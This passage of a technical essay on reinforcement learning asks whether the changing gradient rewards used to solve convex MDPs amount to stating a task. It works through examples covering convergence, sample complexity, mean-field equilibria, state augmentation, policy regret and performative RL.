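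The theorem requires $f$ to be convex, because planes that lie under $f$ can reproduce it only if it has no dents. For any other function, the game gives only a lower bound on the best achievable score. Zahavy and colleagues discuss the example of DIAYN, a method for discovering varied skills, which maximises a measure of how different several occupancies are from one another. That problem isn't convex, although minimising the same measure, as the imitation method GAIL does, is. The cost player's formula still yields the reward that DIAYN uses, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. So even on the most favourable reading, the theorem doesn't show that changing rewards are enough for every goal one could define on occupancies.

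### Getting a single policy

One way to run an average of $K$ policies is to store them all and draw one at random before each run. Another is to compute the stationary policy that has the average occupancy, which is easy with a small table of occupancies but much harder when neural networks represent the policies and the table isn't available.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the random draw takes a lot of memory and meets the constraints only on average, so the deployed policy may violate them badly. They also show, on a constrained task with two actions, that a standard method that updates the policy and the multiplier in turn keeps oscillating, as in Szepesvári's simulation, while their own method settles down.

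Work on *last-iterate* convergence aims for a guarantee about the final policy. Lu and colleagues get one by paying the learner for the randomness of its policy as well as for the reward. Apply the idea to the two-action problem, with a small weight $\tau$ on entropy. The optimal share of A becomes

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)/\tau}},$$

which varies smoothly with the costs and equals 1/2 at $(1,1)$. The tie has gone. In fact, the method ends by freezing the multipliers and solving the problem once more with the resulting fixed reward.

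Because the entropy term is a curved function of the policy, the learner does more than add up rewards for state-action pairs. It handles part of the convex problem itself, so we can't conclude that a fixed reward was enough.

For constrained MDPs, Lu and colleagues prove that a method that updates the policy and the multipliers once per round needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations for its final policy to be within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. A version that solves the learner's problem accurately before each change of the multipliers needs about $1/\epsilon^2$. Unlike many earlier results, neither assumes that the process can start in every state. Two other methods also produce a single policy. *ReLOAD* uses "optimistic" updates, in which the policy and the multipliers are each updated in a way that in effect accounts for the other's next change, and its convergence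 proof covers the last iterate. Lu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, adapt a classic constrained-optimisation technique and test it on continuous control tasks. All three papers deal with constraints, which are only one class of convex goals.

### How much experience it takes

The agent has to learn about its environment by acting in it, so the number of samples it needs is a better measure of efficiency than the number of rounds. Zahavy and colleagues count the samples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum.

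Suppose the agent computes a best response to accuracy $1/k$ in round $k$, and the cost player's average regret falls as $1/K$. Ignoring logarithms, about $1/\epsilon$ rounds are enough. Solving an ordinary MDP to accuracy $1/k$ takes on the order of $k^2$ samples, so these rounds take on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples in total. If the cost player's regret falls only as $1/\sqrt K$, the same reasoning gives $1/\epsilon^4$.

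Solving each round's problem nearly from scratch is wasteful because the reward is about to change. A learner can instead make one update per round. Zahavy and colleagues analyse UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and acts optimally for the most favourable of them. The rewards change each round, but the cost player announces them, so only the transitions are uncertain and the original analysis of UCRL2 applies almost unchanged. The total falls to order $1/\epsilon^2$.

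Both bounds assume an oracle cost player, which meets its regret bound without having to collect data. A real cost player needs the agent's occupancy to compute the gradient, and it has to estimate that occupancy from samples. Zahavy and colleagues note that estimating each policy's occupancy from fresh data would raise the total back to about $1/\epsilon^3$ trajectories. They conjecture that reusing old data to learn the transition probabilities would restore $1/\epsilon^2$.

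Later work largely supports them. For convex constraints on a list of returns, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, already reached $1/\epsilon^2$ without an oracle. Their agent explores once without a reward, then uses the data to plan for each reward the cost player produces. It estimates the returns from one extra episode per round. This works because the cost player needs only a few returns, not the whole occupancy.

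In *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) proved a total regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes for convex functions of the whole occupancy, with unknown transition probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the convex goal changes arbitrarily from one episode to the next. For a goal that stays the same, it corresponds to $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Their learner estimates the transition probabilities from counts, computes its occupancy in the estimated model, and follows the gradient with a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried. This method is close to what Zahavy and colleagues had in mind.

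Those results for the whole occupancy apply to problems small enough to list every state. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend them to large state spaces where a modest number of known features describes the transitions. Their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ trajectories if it collects fresh ones every round. If it instead collects one new trajectory per round and reuses all the old ones, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, up to an error that depends on how expressive the policies are. In both cases the algorithm estimates the occupancy from data, and the guarantee is for the mixture of all the policies.

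Lin and colleagues observe that these exponents match the ones for ordinary rewards in the same setting. This is a fairly strong point in favour of the method, since using an adversary could have made the scaling in $\epsilon$ much worse for convex goals than for linear ones.

### The Deep Sea experiment

Zahavy and colleagues also tested the idea with a deep reinforcement learning agent, for which none of these bounds hold. The environment, Deep Sea, is designed to make exploration hard. It has a single positive reward, which the agent finds only if it takes exactly the right sequence of actions, so an agent that explores haphazardly rarely finds it.

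The agent was Impala, a widely used distributed learning system. Its task was to maximise the ordinary reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy above half the maximum possible in the environment. This entropy constraint is convex, so the task is a convex MDP. The cost player used follow the leader and estimated the occupancy by counting state visits. The baselines were plain Impala and bootstrapped DQN, an agent that trains several value estimates in parallel and explores where they disagree.

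Plain Impala did poorly, but with the entropy floor it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN. This surprised the researchers, because Impala has no mechanism for tracking its uncertainty.

I̶t is a small experiment, and they present it as a proof of concept, with a basic agent and no tuning.

 

The setup also falls outside the theorem, partly because Impala has no regret guarantee. According to the same paper, follow the leader is also harder to use with constraints, since the best multiplier can grow without limit while the agent violates a constraint. The experiment does show that an off-the-shelf agent can make good use of a reward that changes as its own visits accumulate. It is weaker evidence about convex goals themselves, because the comparison with bootstrapped DQN is about how well the agents handle hard exploration, and the entropy floor is mainly there to help with that.

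### The case for vindication

There is a good argument that all this vindicates Sutton. In every round, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with an ordinary table of rewards, and its only task is to maximise the expected sum of a scalar. It never handles a vector of objectives or a constraint, and it never needs to know $f$. It couldn't tell from a single round's table whether the underlying goal was linear or curved. Standard algorithms work as they are or with small changes, and the best current bounds grow no faster in $1/\epsilon$ than those for a fixed reward.

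On this view, convex goals aren't a counterexample to Sutton's wording, because it doesn't require the signal to stay the same. An agent can reach them by only maximising scalar reward, one reward table after another, even though each table depends on what the agent did under the earlier ones.

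## Whether a reward that depends on past behaviour states a task

The argument for vindication looks at one round at a time. The objection is about where each round's table of rewards comes from. With follow the leader as the cost player, the reward in round $k$ is

$$r^k = -\nabla f(\bar d^{\,k-1}),$$

where $\bar d^{\,k-1}$ is the agent's own average occupancy so far. The table is therefore a function of the agent as well as of the world. It is odd to treat something that depends on what an agent has already done as the statement of what it was supposed to do.

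### Where the goal is written

The goal in the two-action problem is to use A and B equally, but someone who saw only the rewards would not guess it. In the first table, both actions have a cost of 1, which looks like indifference. In the second, A has a cost of 2 and B has a cost of 0, which looks like a preference for B. The goal is expressed in $f$, which only the cost player has.

The formal definitions have the same division. For Zahavy and colleagues, an ordinary MDP with average returns is a list of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, $(S,A,P,R)$. A convex MDP is $(S,A,P,f)$, with the function $f$ in place of the reward. The changing reward appears only in the algorithm that solves the problem. Work on several agents follows the same pattern. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies two players with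 opposed goals in a shared environment and defines each player's preferences as a utility function over occupancies. The gradient of that function comes in later, when a player estimates how to improve its policy, and replaces the reward in a standard estimator.

For constrained problems, the learner in Szepesvári's scheme receives one merged reward. But *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that updating the weights in that reward requires estimating the policy's return under each constraining reward. The part of the scheme that sets the learner's reward therefore still uses the separate objectives.

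Value functions help explain why the gradient can only stand in for the goal. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so an agent can judge a state without knowing how much time it spends elsewhere. Kalogiannis and colleagues note that this relation fails for utilities over occupancies, and the usual value functions no longer exist. When $f$ is nonlinear, the value of one more visit to a state depends on how often the agent goes there overall. Freezing the gradient for a round restores value functions, but only for that round's fixed table of rewards.

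### Do two agents face the same reward?

If a reward states a task, it should be the same for every agent that attempts it. For example, two chess programs may earn very different totals, but both receive a reward of 1 for a win.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, rely on this property. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) explains that one would infer an agent's reward instead of just copying its behaviour because the reward is a more "succinct and transferable definition of the task".

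The changing reward does not transfer between agents. Suppose three agents face the two-action problem with the same $f$. In round 1, the first takes A, the second takes B, and the third mixes evenly. Their costs in round 2 are then $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. The first two agents have opposite incentives, although they differ only in their past. A new agent that trained on the first agent's round-2 costs and kept the resulting policy would always play B, which has the worst possible score.

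Exploration gives the same result. Under the entropy reward from the previous section, a state gives a reward of about $-0.3$ to an agent that has spent half its past there and about $3.6$ to an agent that has spent a hundredth of its past there.

### Does more reward mean the goal is better met?

A fixed reward states a task by definition, because the return is the measure of success. The five rounds worked through earlier are enough for a small test of the changing reward by hand. The test compares the alternating agent from that run with an agent that mixes A and B evenly in every round. Each agent faces the costs that its own history produces.

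| Round | Costs for the alternating agent | It plays | It pays | Costs for the mixing agent | It pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | A | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | B | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | A | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (4/3, 2/3) | B | 2/3 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | A | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

In rounds 2 to 5, once the rewards depend on behaviour, the alternating agent receives a total reward of −8/3 and the mixing agent receives −4. The alternating agent gets more reward but ends further from the goal, since its average after five rounds scores 0.52 and the mixing agent's scores 0.50, which is the minimum.

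The cost player assigns a low cost to an action the agent has neglected. The alternating agent therefore creates an imbalance in one round and benefits from correcting it in the next, while the mixing agent never has an imbalance to correct.

This example is only limited evidence on its own. The reward does contain some information about the goal, since an agent that always plays A receives a penalty of 2 in every round after the first and does worst. The alternating agent's advantage per round also shrinks towards zero, because the penalty for B in an even round $k$ is $1-1/(k-1)$.

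With a different target the mismatch is permanent. Suppose the goal is to imitate an expert who uses A three times in four, and $f$ is the sum of squared differences. A perfect imitator has a gradient of zero and so earns nothing. An agent that uses A only five times in eight faces costs of $(-\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and earns $\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$ in every round. An agent whose average approaches the expert's can't keep earning this much, however it gets there, because all its costs go to zero.

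One could object that this depends on how the designer writes $f$, and it does. B's share is always one minus A's, so $2(d_B-\tfrac14)^2$ expresses the same goal. With that formula the imperfect imitator faces penalties of $(0,\tfrac12)$ and incurs $\tfrac3{16}$ per round, so the perfect imitator comes out ahead. In both versions A's penalty is smaller than B's by $\tfrac12$, and that difference is all the learner needs to choose its next policy. But the ranking of the two agents by total reward has flipped although the goal is the same. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because it shows that total reward isn't a property of the goal.

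None of this affects the convergence theorem, which relies on regret and not on ranking agents by the reward they collect. The alternating agent and the mixing agent both have zero regret over the five rounds, but the cost player has zero regret only against the mixing agent.

### A reward that depends on the crowd

*Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2021) explains precisely what kind of object this reward is, using *mean-field games*. These games model a population of identical agents so large that no single agent affects the whole. Each agent's reward can depend on what the population is doing, so it has the form $R(s,a,d)$, where $d$ is the distribution of the population over states and actions.

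Suppose drivers choose between roads A and B. Let $x$ be the share on A, and let the delays be $2x$ on A and $2(1-x)$ on B, the same as the costs in the two-action problem. When three in four drivers take A, the delays are 3/2 and 1/2, and any one driver would do better on B. When the drivers split evenly, both delays are 1 and nobody gains by switching, so the split is a *Nash equilibrium*. The *exploitability* of the population's policy is the most that one driver could gain by deviating while everyone else continues to follow it. It is 2 if everyone takes A, 3/4 if three in four do, and 0 at the even split.

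Geist and colleagues set $R(\cdot,\cdot,d)=-\nabla f(d)$ and prove that, for convex $f$, the policies that solve the convex MDP are exactly the Nash equilibria of this game. The proof uses an inequality from the previous section: at a solution $d^*$, the slope of $f$ towards any other achievable occupancy is never negative. In the game, this means that no member of the population can get more reward by changing its policy. As Geist and colleagues point out, the population is fictional, because $d$ is the occupancy of a single policy, so the agent's reward depends on its own behaviour.

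$R(s,a,d)$ differs from a fixed reward in two ways, and the first is size. A fixed reward for two actions consists of two numbers, whereas this reward has two numbers for every value of the continuous variable $d$. Çelikok and colleagues observe that such rewards are not tables even when the states and actions are finite, so inferring one from data requires first choosing a family of functions.

The other, more important difference is that the solution is an equilibrium, meaning a policy that is a best response to the reward it generates, and it need not be the policy with the largest total reward. Drivers can all be at equilibrium and still have longer delays than under another arrangement. Geist and colleagues therefore discuss two ways to measure an algorithm's progress other than the reward collected. One is the value of the goal function, whose best value is usually unknown. The other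 is exploitability, which is known to be zero at a solution but takes an extra best-response computation to evaluate.

Exploitability does much better on the second test. Because $f$ is convex, a policy's score can't exceed the minimum by more than its exploitability. After five rounds, the alternating agent's average has an exploitability of 0.24, and its score exceeds the minimum by 0.02. For the mixing agent, both are zero. So one can use the changing reward to tell how well the agent is doing by calculating what a deviation would earn, but not by adding up past rewards.

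Çelikok and colleagues use the equilibrium view to infer rewards, and their main example is relevant to the first test. A captain can sail to one of three ports, with rewards of 10, 5 and 1, through waters where some squares give a reward of −100. The ship always goes where the captain steers, so the best plan is a narrow route to the first port. But the captain, who is under mental strain and likely to make mistakes, heads for the second port along a path that leaves more room for error. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for fixed rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, so it rules out the true reward, under which only the narrow route is optimal. Çelikok and colleagues instead look for all the rewards $R(s,a,d)$ for which the captain's behaviour is an equilibrium.

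They also remark that a different captain might manage the narrow route in the same waters. In their model, the strained captain incurs a penalty for straying from low-effort habits, and this penalty depends on the captain's own occupancy $d$. The values of the ports and the dangerous squares are the same for both captains. This fits the objection well, because the part of the reward that transfers between agents is the part that doesn't depend on $d$. But it doesn't settle the matter, because mental strain is arguably not part of the captain's task, whereas using A and B equally is the whole task in the two-action problem and can't be put into a part of the reward that ignores $d$.

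### The rule is fixed even if its output is not

A defender can reply that the task is defined by the rule that produces the rewards. The rule $-\nabla f$ is the same for every agent and never changes, even though its output does. Likewise, a coach who tells every runner to beat their own best time gives them all the same task, although each has a different time to beat.

This answers the first test well. Two agents with the same history would get the same reward, so the reward depends on the agent in a systematic way. The rule as a whole also determines the goal, because anyone who knows the gradient at every occupancy can recover $f$ up to a constant.

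But then the rule is $f$ in another notation. A function on the whole set of occupancies states the task, and no single table of scalars does. Calling that function a reward would make the reward hypothesis nearly empty for goals of this kind, because "reward" would then cover any rule that somebody could derive from the goal. Any smooth function of the occupancy has a gradient that could supply such a rule, even if the function is non-convex and following the gradient may lead to a local minimum that is not the global one.

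The rule also depends on the choice of solver. Zahavy and colleagues allow any combination of cost player and policy player. Suppose the agent played A in round 1. Follow the leader then sets the costs at $(2,0)$, while the simplest form of online mirror descent, with a step size of one half, sets them at $(1.25,\,0.75)$. The reward differs even though the environment, the goal and the agent's past are the same. If the reward stated the task, replacing the cost player would change the task, but nobody describes it that way.

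Adding the agent's record to the state turns the rule into a fixed reward, but it creates a larger environment with its own incentives. The fixed-rule reply also doesn't help with the second test, because the rule is the same for the alternating agent and the mixing agent and still gives more reward to the one further from the goal.

### Changing rewards in practice

Another reply is that researchers often change rewards and still call it reinforcement learning. A curriculum gives the agent easier tasks before harder ones. An exploration bonus adds reward for states that the agent has rarely visited. The imitation method GAIL trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and gives the agent less reward where the classifier identifies the behaviour as the agent's. Zahavy and colleagues show that several such methods, including GAIL, are instances of their game.

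The examples are good evidence that changing rewards work as a tool, but much weaker evidence that those rewards state tasks, because in each case the agent's goal is specified separately. A curriculum usually leads up to a final task, with a reward that can stay fixed. In GAIL the goal is to match the expert. If the agent succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than chance at telling the two apart, so the reward is the same everywhere and no longer favours the expert's behaviour over any other.

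An exploration bonus can be added to a task's reward or be the whole reward. A formula from Geist and colleagues helps to separate the two cases. It covers goals that add an ordinary return to a function of the state distribution, and it splits the reward into a fixed part, $r(s,a)$, and a part that depends on how often the agent visits each state. In the Deep Sea experiment, the fixed part was the task, so researchers can judge the agent by its ordinary return and ignore the bonus. In pure exploration, the fixed part is zero, so they have to measure success by the entropy itself.

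### What Sutton's wording allows

The last reply is the literal one, that Sutton's wording doesn't require the signal to be fixed. On this point the defenders are right.

But the wording also requires the agent to maximise the expected sum of the signal, which could be the sum within a round or the sum across rounds. The learner maximises the sum within each round, but in the two-action problem this produces the policies "always A" and "always B", which both have the worst possible score. Across rounds, the alternating agent gets a higher sum than the mixing agent, and in the first version of the imitation problem an imperfect imitator gets a higher sum than a perfect one. Neither sum represents the goal well. The learner in Zahavy and colleagues' simplest method also doesn't aim to maximise the sum across rounds, because it plays a best response to each table.

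## What happens when the agent maximises the changing reward over the long run

A defender of scalar reward can turn the changing reward into a fixed one by enlarging the state. With follow the leader as the cost player, the reward depends on the past only through the agent's average occupancy $\bar d$. If the state also contains $\bar d$ and the number of rounds so far, $-\nabla f(\bar d)$ becomes a fixed function of the current state and action. The larger process is still Markov, because the old average, the round number and the agent's latest behaviour determine the new average. For constrained problems, the state can contain the Lagrange multipliers instead.

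On this view, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP, but a larger one. The defence works if an agent that maximises its total reward in the larger MDP also reaches the original goal.

### Multipliers as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for constrained problems in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example is a monitoring task with a base and two regions. From the base, the agent has to go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every state solves the task, since the agent then splits its time equally among the base and the two regions.

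No weighting of the rewards makes this solution the only optimal one. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in region 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can, which leaves too little time for the regions. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent stays in region 1 forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal. The same tie arises in the two-action problem, but here the agent has to move around.

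Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as input. During training, they draw states and multipliers at random and give the agent the reward

$$r_\lambda = r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(r_i - c_i),$$

where $r_0$ is the main reward and $c_i$ is the threshold for the average of $r_i$. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this step. Once training is over, the multipliers start at zero and the agent acts for $T_0$ steps at a time. After each stretch, every multiplier changes by the rule

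$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(\text{average of } r_i - c_i)\big),$$

with step size $\eta$. Apart from the floor at zero, each multiplier is a running record of the shortfall.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every threshold by a margin, and that each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run averages. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet all the thresholds with probability 1, and its expected main reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far the rewards can be from their thresholds. As in the convergence theorem for convex MDPs, the guarantee doesn't cover the latest policy.

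In the monitoring experiment, the agent switched between always staying in region 1 and always leaving it. Neither behaviour solves the task by itself, but averaged over 1,000 stretches of ten steps, the agent spent the required third of its time in region 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran a standard method whose policy doesn't take the multipliers as input. After the multiplier for region 1 passed 1, that policy needed roughly 8,000 more stretches to switch, because the agent had to relearn what to do. In a larger test, an agent on a 10-by-10 square had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

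### What the larger state costs

A multiplier can take any non-negative value, so the larger process has infinitely many states even if the original has three, and the classical results for finite MDPs no longer apply directly. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) keeps the number of states finite by rounding a running tally of constraint violations to a grid. For a run of $T$ steps, the grid has about $4T^{3/2}$ points, or about four million for 10,000 steps. The designer knows the rule for updating the tally, so the agent doesn't have to learn it, but the agent must still compute a value for each combination of tally and original state.

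A bigger problem for the argument is that the goal is now part of the transition rule. In the monitoring task, the required third appears in the formula that updates the multipliers. If the designer lowers the requirement to a quarter, the larger process changes, even though the base and the regions stay the same. For a general convex goal, the designer needs $f$ to compute the reward from $\bar d$. So even with the enlarged state, the designer must first state the goal in another form. The updates also have to keep running for as long as the agent acts.

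I don't

 think these costs are fatal, since researchers often add memory to a state, as in the earlier example with the square root of a running total. What matters more is how an agent would behave in the larger process.

### An agent that stops short

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call the larger process an MDP, but their agent doesn't maximise total reward in it. They hold the multipliers fixed during training, so the agent learns the best policy for each value as if that value would last forever. It never learns that falling short of a constraint now raises that constraint's multiplier later. Their theorem is therefore about an agent that best-responds to the current multipliers, as in the simplest method of Zahavy and colleagues.

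The following example, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows what a far-sighted agent would do. There is one state with two actions, and the goal is to use A 80 per cent of the time:

$$f(d) = (d_A-0.8)^2 + (d_B-0.2)^2.$$

Follow the leader sets the costs. Suppose the agent has settled at a share $p$ of A, so that its past average is also $p$. A then costs $2(p-0.8)$ and B costs $-2(p-0.8)$, and in each round the agent pays

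$$2(p-0.8)\,p - 2(p-0.8)(1-p) = 2(p-0.8)(2p-1).$$

| Share of A | Costs of A and B | Agent pays per round | $f(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.65 | (−0.3, 0.3) | −0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 | 0.08 |

An agent at the target earns nothing, while an agent at 0.65 earns 0.09 per round, the most it can earn at any settled share. By using A less than the target requires, the agent keeps the penalty on A negative, so it receives a bonus each time it uses A. If it used A more often, it would receive the bonus more often, but each bonus would be smaller.

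The imperfect imitator in the previous section also earned more than the perfect one. In the larger process, the agent can observe $\bar d$ and plan around it, so it has an incentive to imitate imperfectly.

An agent that knows when the run will end can do better still. It can use both actions equally for the first 55 per cent of the rounds, without losing any reward, and then use only A. Over a long run it earns about 0.149 per round and finishes with A's share at 0.725. But no agent can keep its average reward above 0.09 by a fixed margin indefinitely. If the reward in round $k$ is weighted by $1/k$, the terms that come from changes in A's share almost cancel, leaving a weighted average reward of at most 0.09. Settling at a share of 0.65 is therefore optimal for the long-run average.

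Rewriting the goal in an equivalent form changes how far the agent misses the target and in which direction. The target share of A is 0.8, but the best settled share is 0.9 when the goal is written as $2(d_B-0.2)^2$ and 0.4 when it is written as $2(d_A-0.8)^2$.

### Regret when the reward reacts

The example doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the theorem requires low regret. Regret compares what the agent earned with what fixed alternatives would have earned against the same costs. The agent at 0.65 faces costs of $(-0.3, 0.3)$ in every round. Against those costs, "always A" would have earned 0.3 per round instead of 0.09, so the agent's average regret is 0.21. The agent at the target faces costs of zero and has no regret.

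But if the agent at 0.65 had really always chosen A, it wouldn't have earned 0.3. Its average share would have risen to 1, and A would have cost 0.4. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning for this reason. It describes an impossible situation in which the adversary reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. They define *policy regret* instead:

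$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Here $X_1,\dots,X_t$ are the player's actions and $\ell_t$ is the loss in round $t$, which can depend on all of them. The losses for the alternative $y$ are now those the player would have incurred by playing $y$ in every round.

If we treat each share of A as an action, the agent at the target has an average policy regret of 0.09, because it could have earned that much more per round by settling at 0.65. The agent at 0.65 has no policy regret in the long run. No agent can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low here, because low ordinary regret brings the average share to 0.8 and the earnings to zero.

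Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that the two measures can conflict in this way. A familiar example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the player's last move. Betrayal brings more reward in any single round, so only a player who nearly always betrays has low ordinary regret. Yet constant cooperation would have brought more reward overall.

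The same paper has a more encouraging result, which is that two players also have low policy regret if both use stable low-regret algorithms, meaning algorithms whose choices depend little on the last few rounds. Even if this applies to the cost player and the policy player, it only considers deviations over the most recent $m$ rounds, where $m$ is small compared with $\sqrt T$. A deviation that short barely changes the average occupancy, so the result does not cover the agent at 0.65, which deviates for the whole run.

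Low policy regret can also be hard to achieve. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee it against every adaptive adversary, since an adversary could punish the player forever for its first action. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the player can take an algorithm with total regret of order $\sqrt T$ and achieve policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ by repeating each action in long blocks. Follow the leader depends equally on every past round, so the $T^{2/3}$ bound doesn't apply to it. This difficulty hardly matters for convex MDPs, because the agent in the example would miss the goal even with low policy regret.

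### Stable policies and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments that change in response to the policy in use, as when a recommender system changes how its users behave. Let $V(\pi';\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi'$ in the environment that policy $\pi$ brings about. A policy $\pi$ is *performatively optimal* if it maximises $V(\pi;\pi)$, its return once the environment has responded to it. It is *performatively stable* if no other policy $\pi'$ would do better in the environment $\pi$ brings about, so that $V(\pi';\pi) \le V(\pi;\pi)$ for every $\pi'$.

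Their example also has one state and two actions. If the agent plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, $a$ gives a reward of $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ and $b$ gives $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$, for a small positive $\epsilon$. Always playing $b$ is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Playing $a$ a quarter of the time earns the maximum, $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$ per step, but isn't stable because $b$ then gives more than $a$.

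In the example with the 80 per cent target, 0.8 is the only stable share, and 0.65 is the performatively optimal one. The match between the goal's solution and the stable share holds for convex goals in general. Restated in these terms, Geist and colleagues' theorem about mean-field games is that the solutions of a convex MDP are exactly the policies that are stable under the reward $-\nabla f(d)$.

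Researchers on performative reinforcement learning usually want the optimal policy but settle for a stable one. Mandal and colleagues reach a stable policy by repeatedly deploying a policy, observing the changed environment, and retraining as if it would stay that way. A penalty keeps successive policies from changing too much. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends this to large state spaces and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the stable policies of earlier work suboptimal and looks for an algorithm that finds the optimal one.

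That preference makes sense if the reward is what the designer wants, such as sales from a recommender system. In a convex MDP, the designer wants $f$ to be low, and the reward is only a means of lowering it. An algorithm that found the performatively optimal policy would move the agent from 0.8 to 0.65.

### Keeping the term that the learner ignores

There is a way to make a far-sighted agent pursue the goal. The learner ignores the term $f^*(\lambda)$ in the game's payoff because it can't change that term within a round. Over many rounds it can, since its behaviour determines $\lambda$. Suppose the designer puts the term back. An agent that has settled at $d$ then pays

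$$\nabla f(d)\cdot d - f^*(\nabla f(d)) = f(d),$$

because the tangent plane at $d$ touches $f$ there. In the example, the agent at 0.65 now pays 0.045 per round and the agent at 0.8 pays nothing.

The repair also works for agents that never settle on a fixed policy. By the proof of the convergence theorem, $f$ of the average occupancy exceeds the average payoff by at most the cost player's average regret. Under suitable conditions on $f$, this regret is low whatever the agent does. An agent that minimises its long-run average payoff therefore also minimises $f$ of its average occupancy.

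For constraints, the corresponding term is the $-\lambda_i c_i$ in the reward that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use. Take a single constraint, and let $g$ be the average of $r_1-c_1$ over one stretch. An inequality from their proof implies that over $K$ stretches the sum of $\lambda g$ is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_0^2-\lambda_K^2}{2\eta} + K\,\frac{\eta B^2}{2}.$$

If the agent kept falling short, $\lambda_K$ would grow in proportion to $K$ and the agent's loss in proportion to $K^2$. So even an agent that anticipated the updates would have good reason to meet the threshold in the long run.

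The incentive is quite different if the reward omits the constant and is just $r_0+\lambda r_1$. Suppose the agent settles at an average $q$ of $r_1$, below the threshold $c$. The multiplier then grows in proportion to $c-q$, and the agent collects $\lambda q$, so its best choice is $q=c/2$. In the two-action simulation from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, where the agent has to take the first action at least half the time, a far-sighted agent with this reward would take it only a quarter of the time. The constant is easy to leave out because it doesn't affect the best response to a fixed $\lambda$.

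Yu and colleagues design their reward for a far-sighted agent from the start. Their state includes the tally $z$ of constraint violations, and the reward for a step that changes the tally from $z$ to $z'$ is

$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero while the agent has a surplus. For violations, it grows quadratically at first and then linearly, which keeps the reward for each step bounded. The differences cancel over the run, so the total is the ordinary reward minus a penalty for the final tally. The algorithm keeps both the regret and the total violation at order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. It doesn't use changing multipliers because each change alters the value functions and makes such a rate hard to prove. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) similarly adds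 the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward when the agent violates a constraint. In its experiments, this method outperformed leading methods on return, constraint satisfaction or both.

The same method works for any goal $f$. The reward in round $k$ is minus the increase in $k f(\bar d^k)$ since the previous round, so the rewards over $K$ rounds sum to exactly $-K f(\bar d^K)$. This reward is scalar and a fixed function of the larger state, and maximising its sum means pursuing the goal. One difference is that it scores each run by its own average, so an agent that tosses a coin once and repeats the chosen action no longer gets credit for an even split across runs.

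Scalar reward succeeds here because the designer has written $f$ into the reward and added enough memory to apply it as a penalty in increments. The method needs neither an adversarial cost player nor a convex $f$, so the theorem about convex MDPs adds nothing to it.

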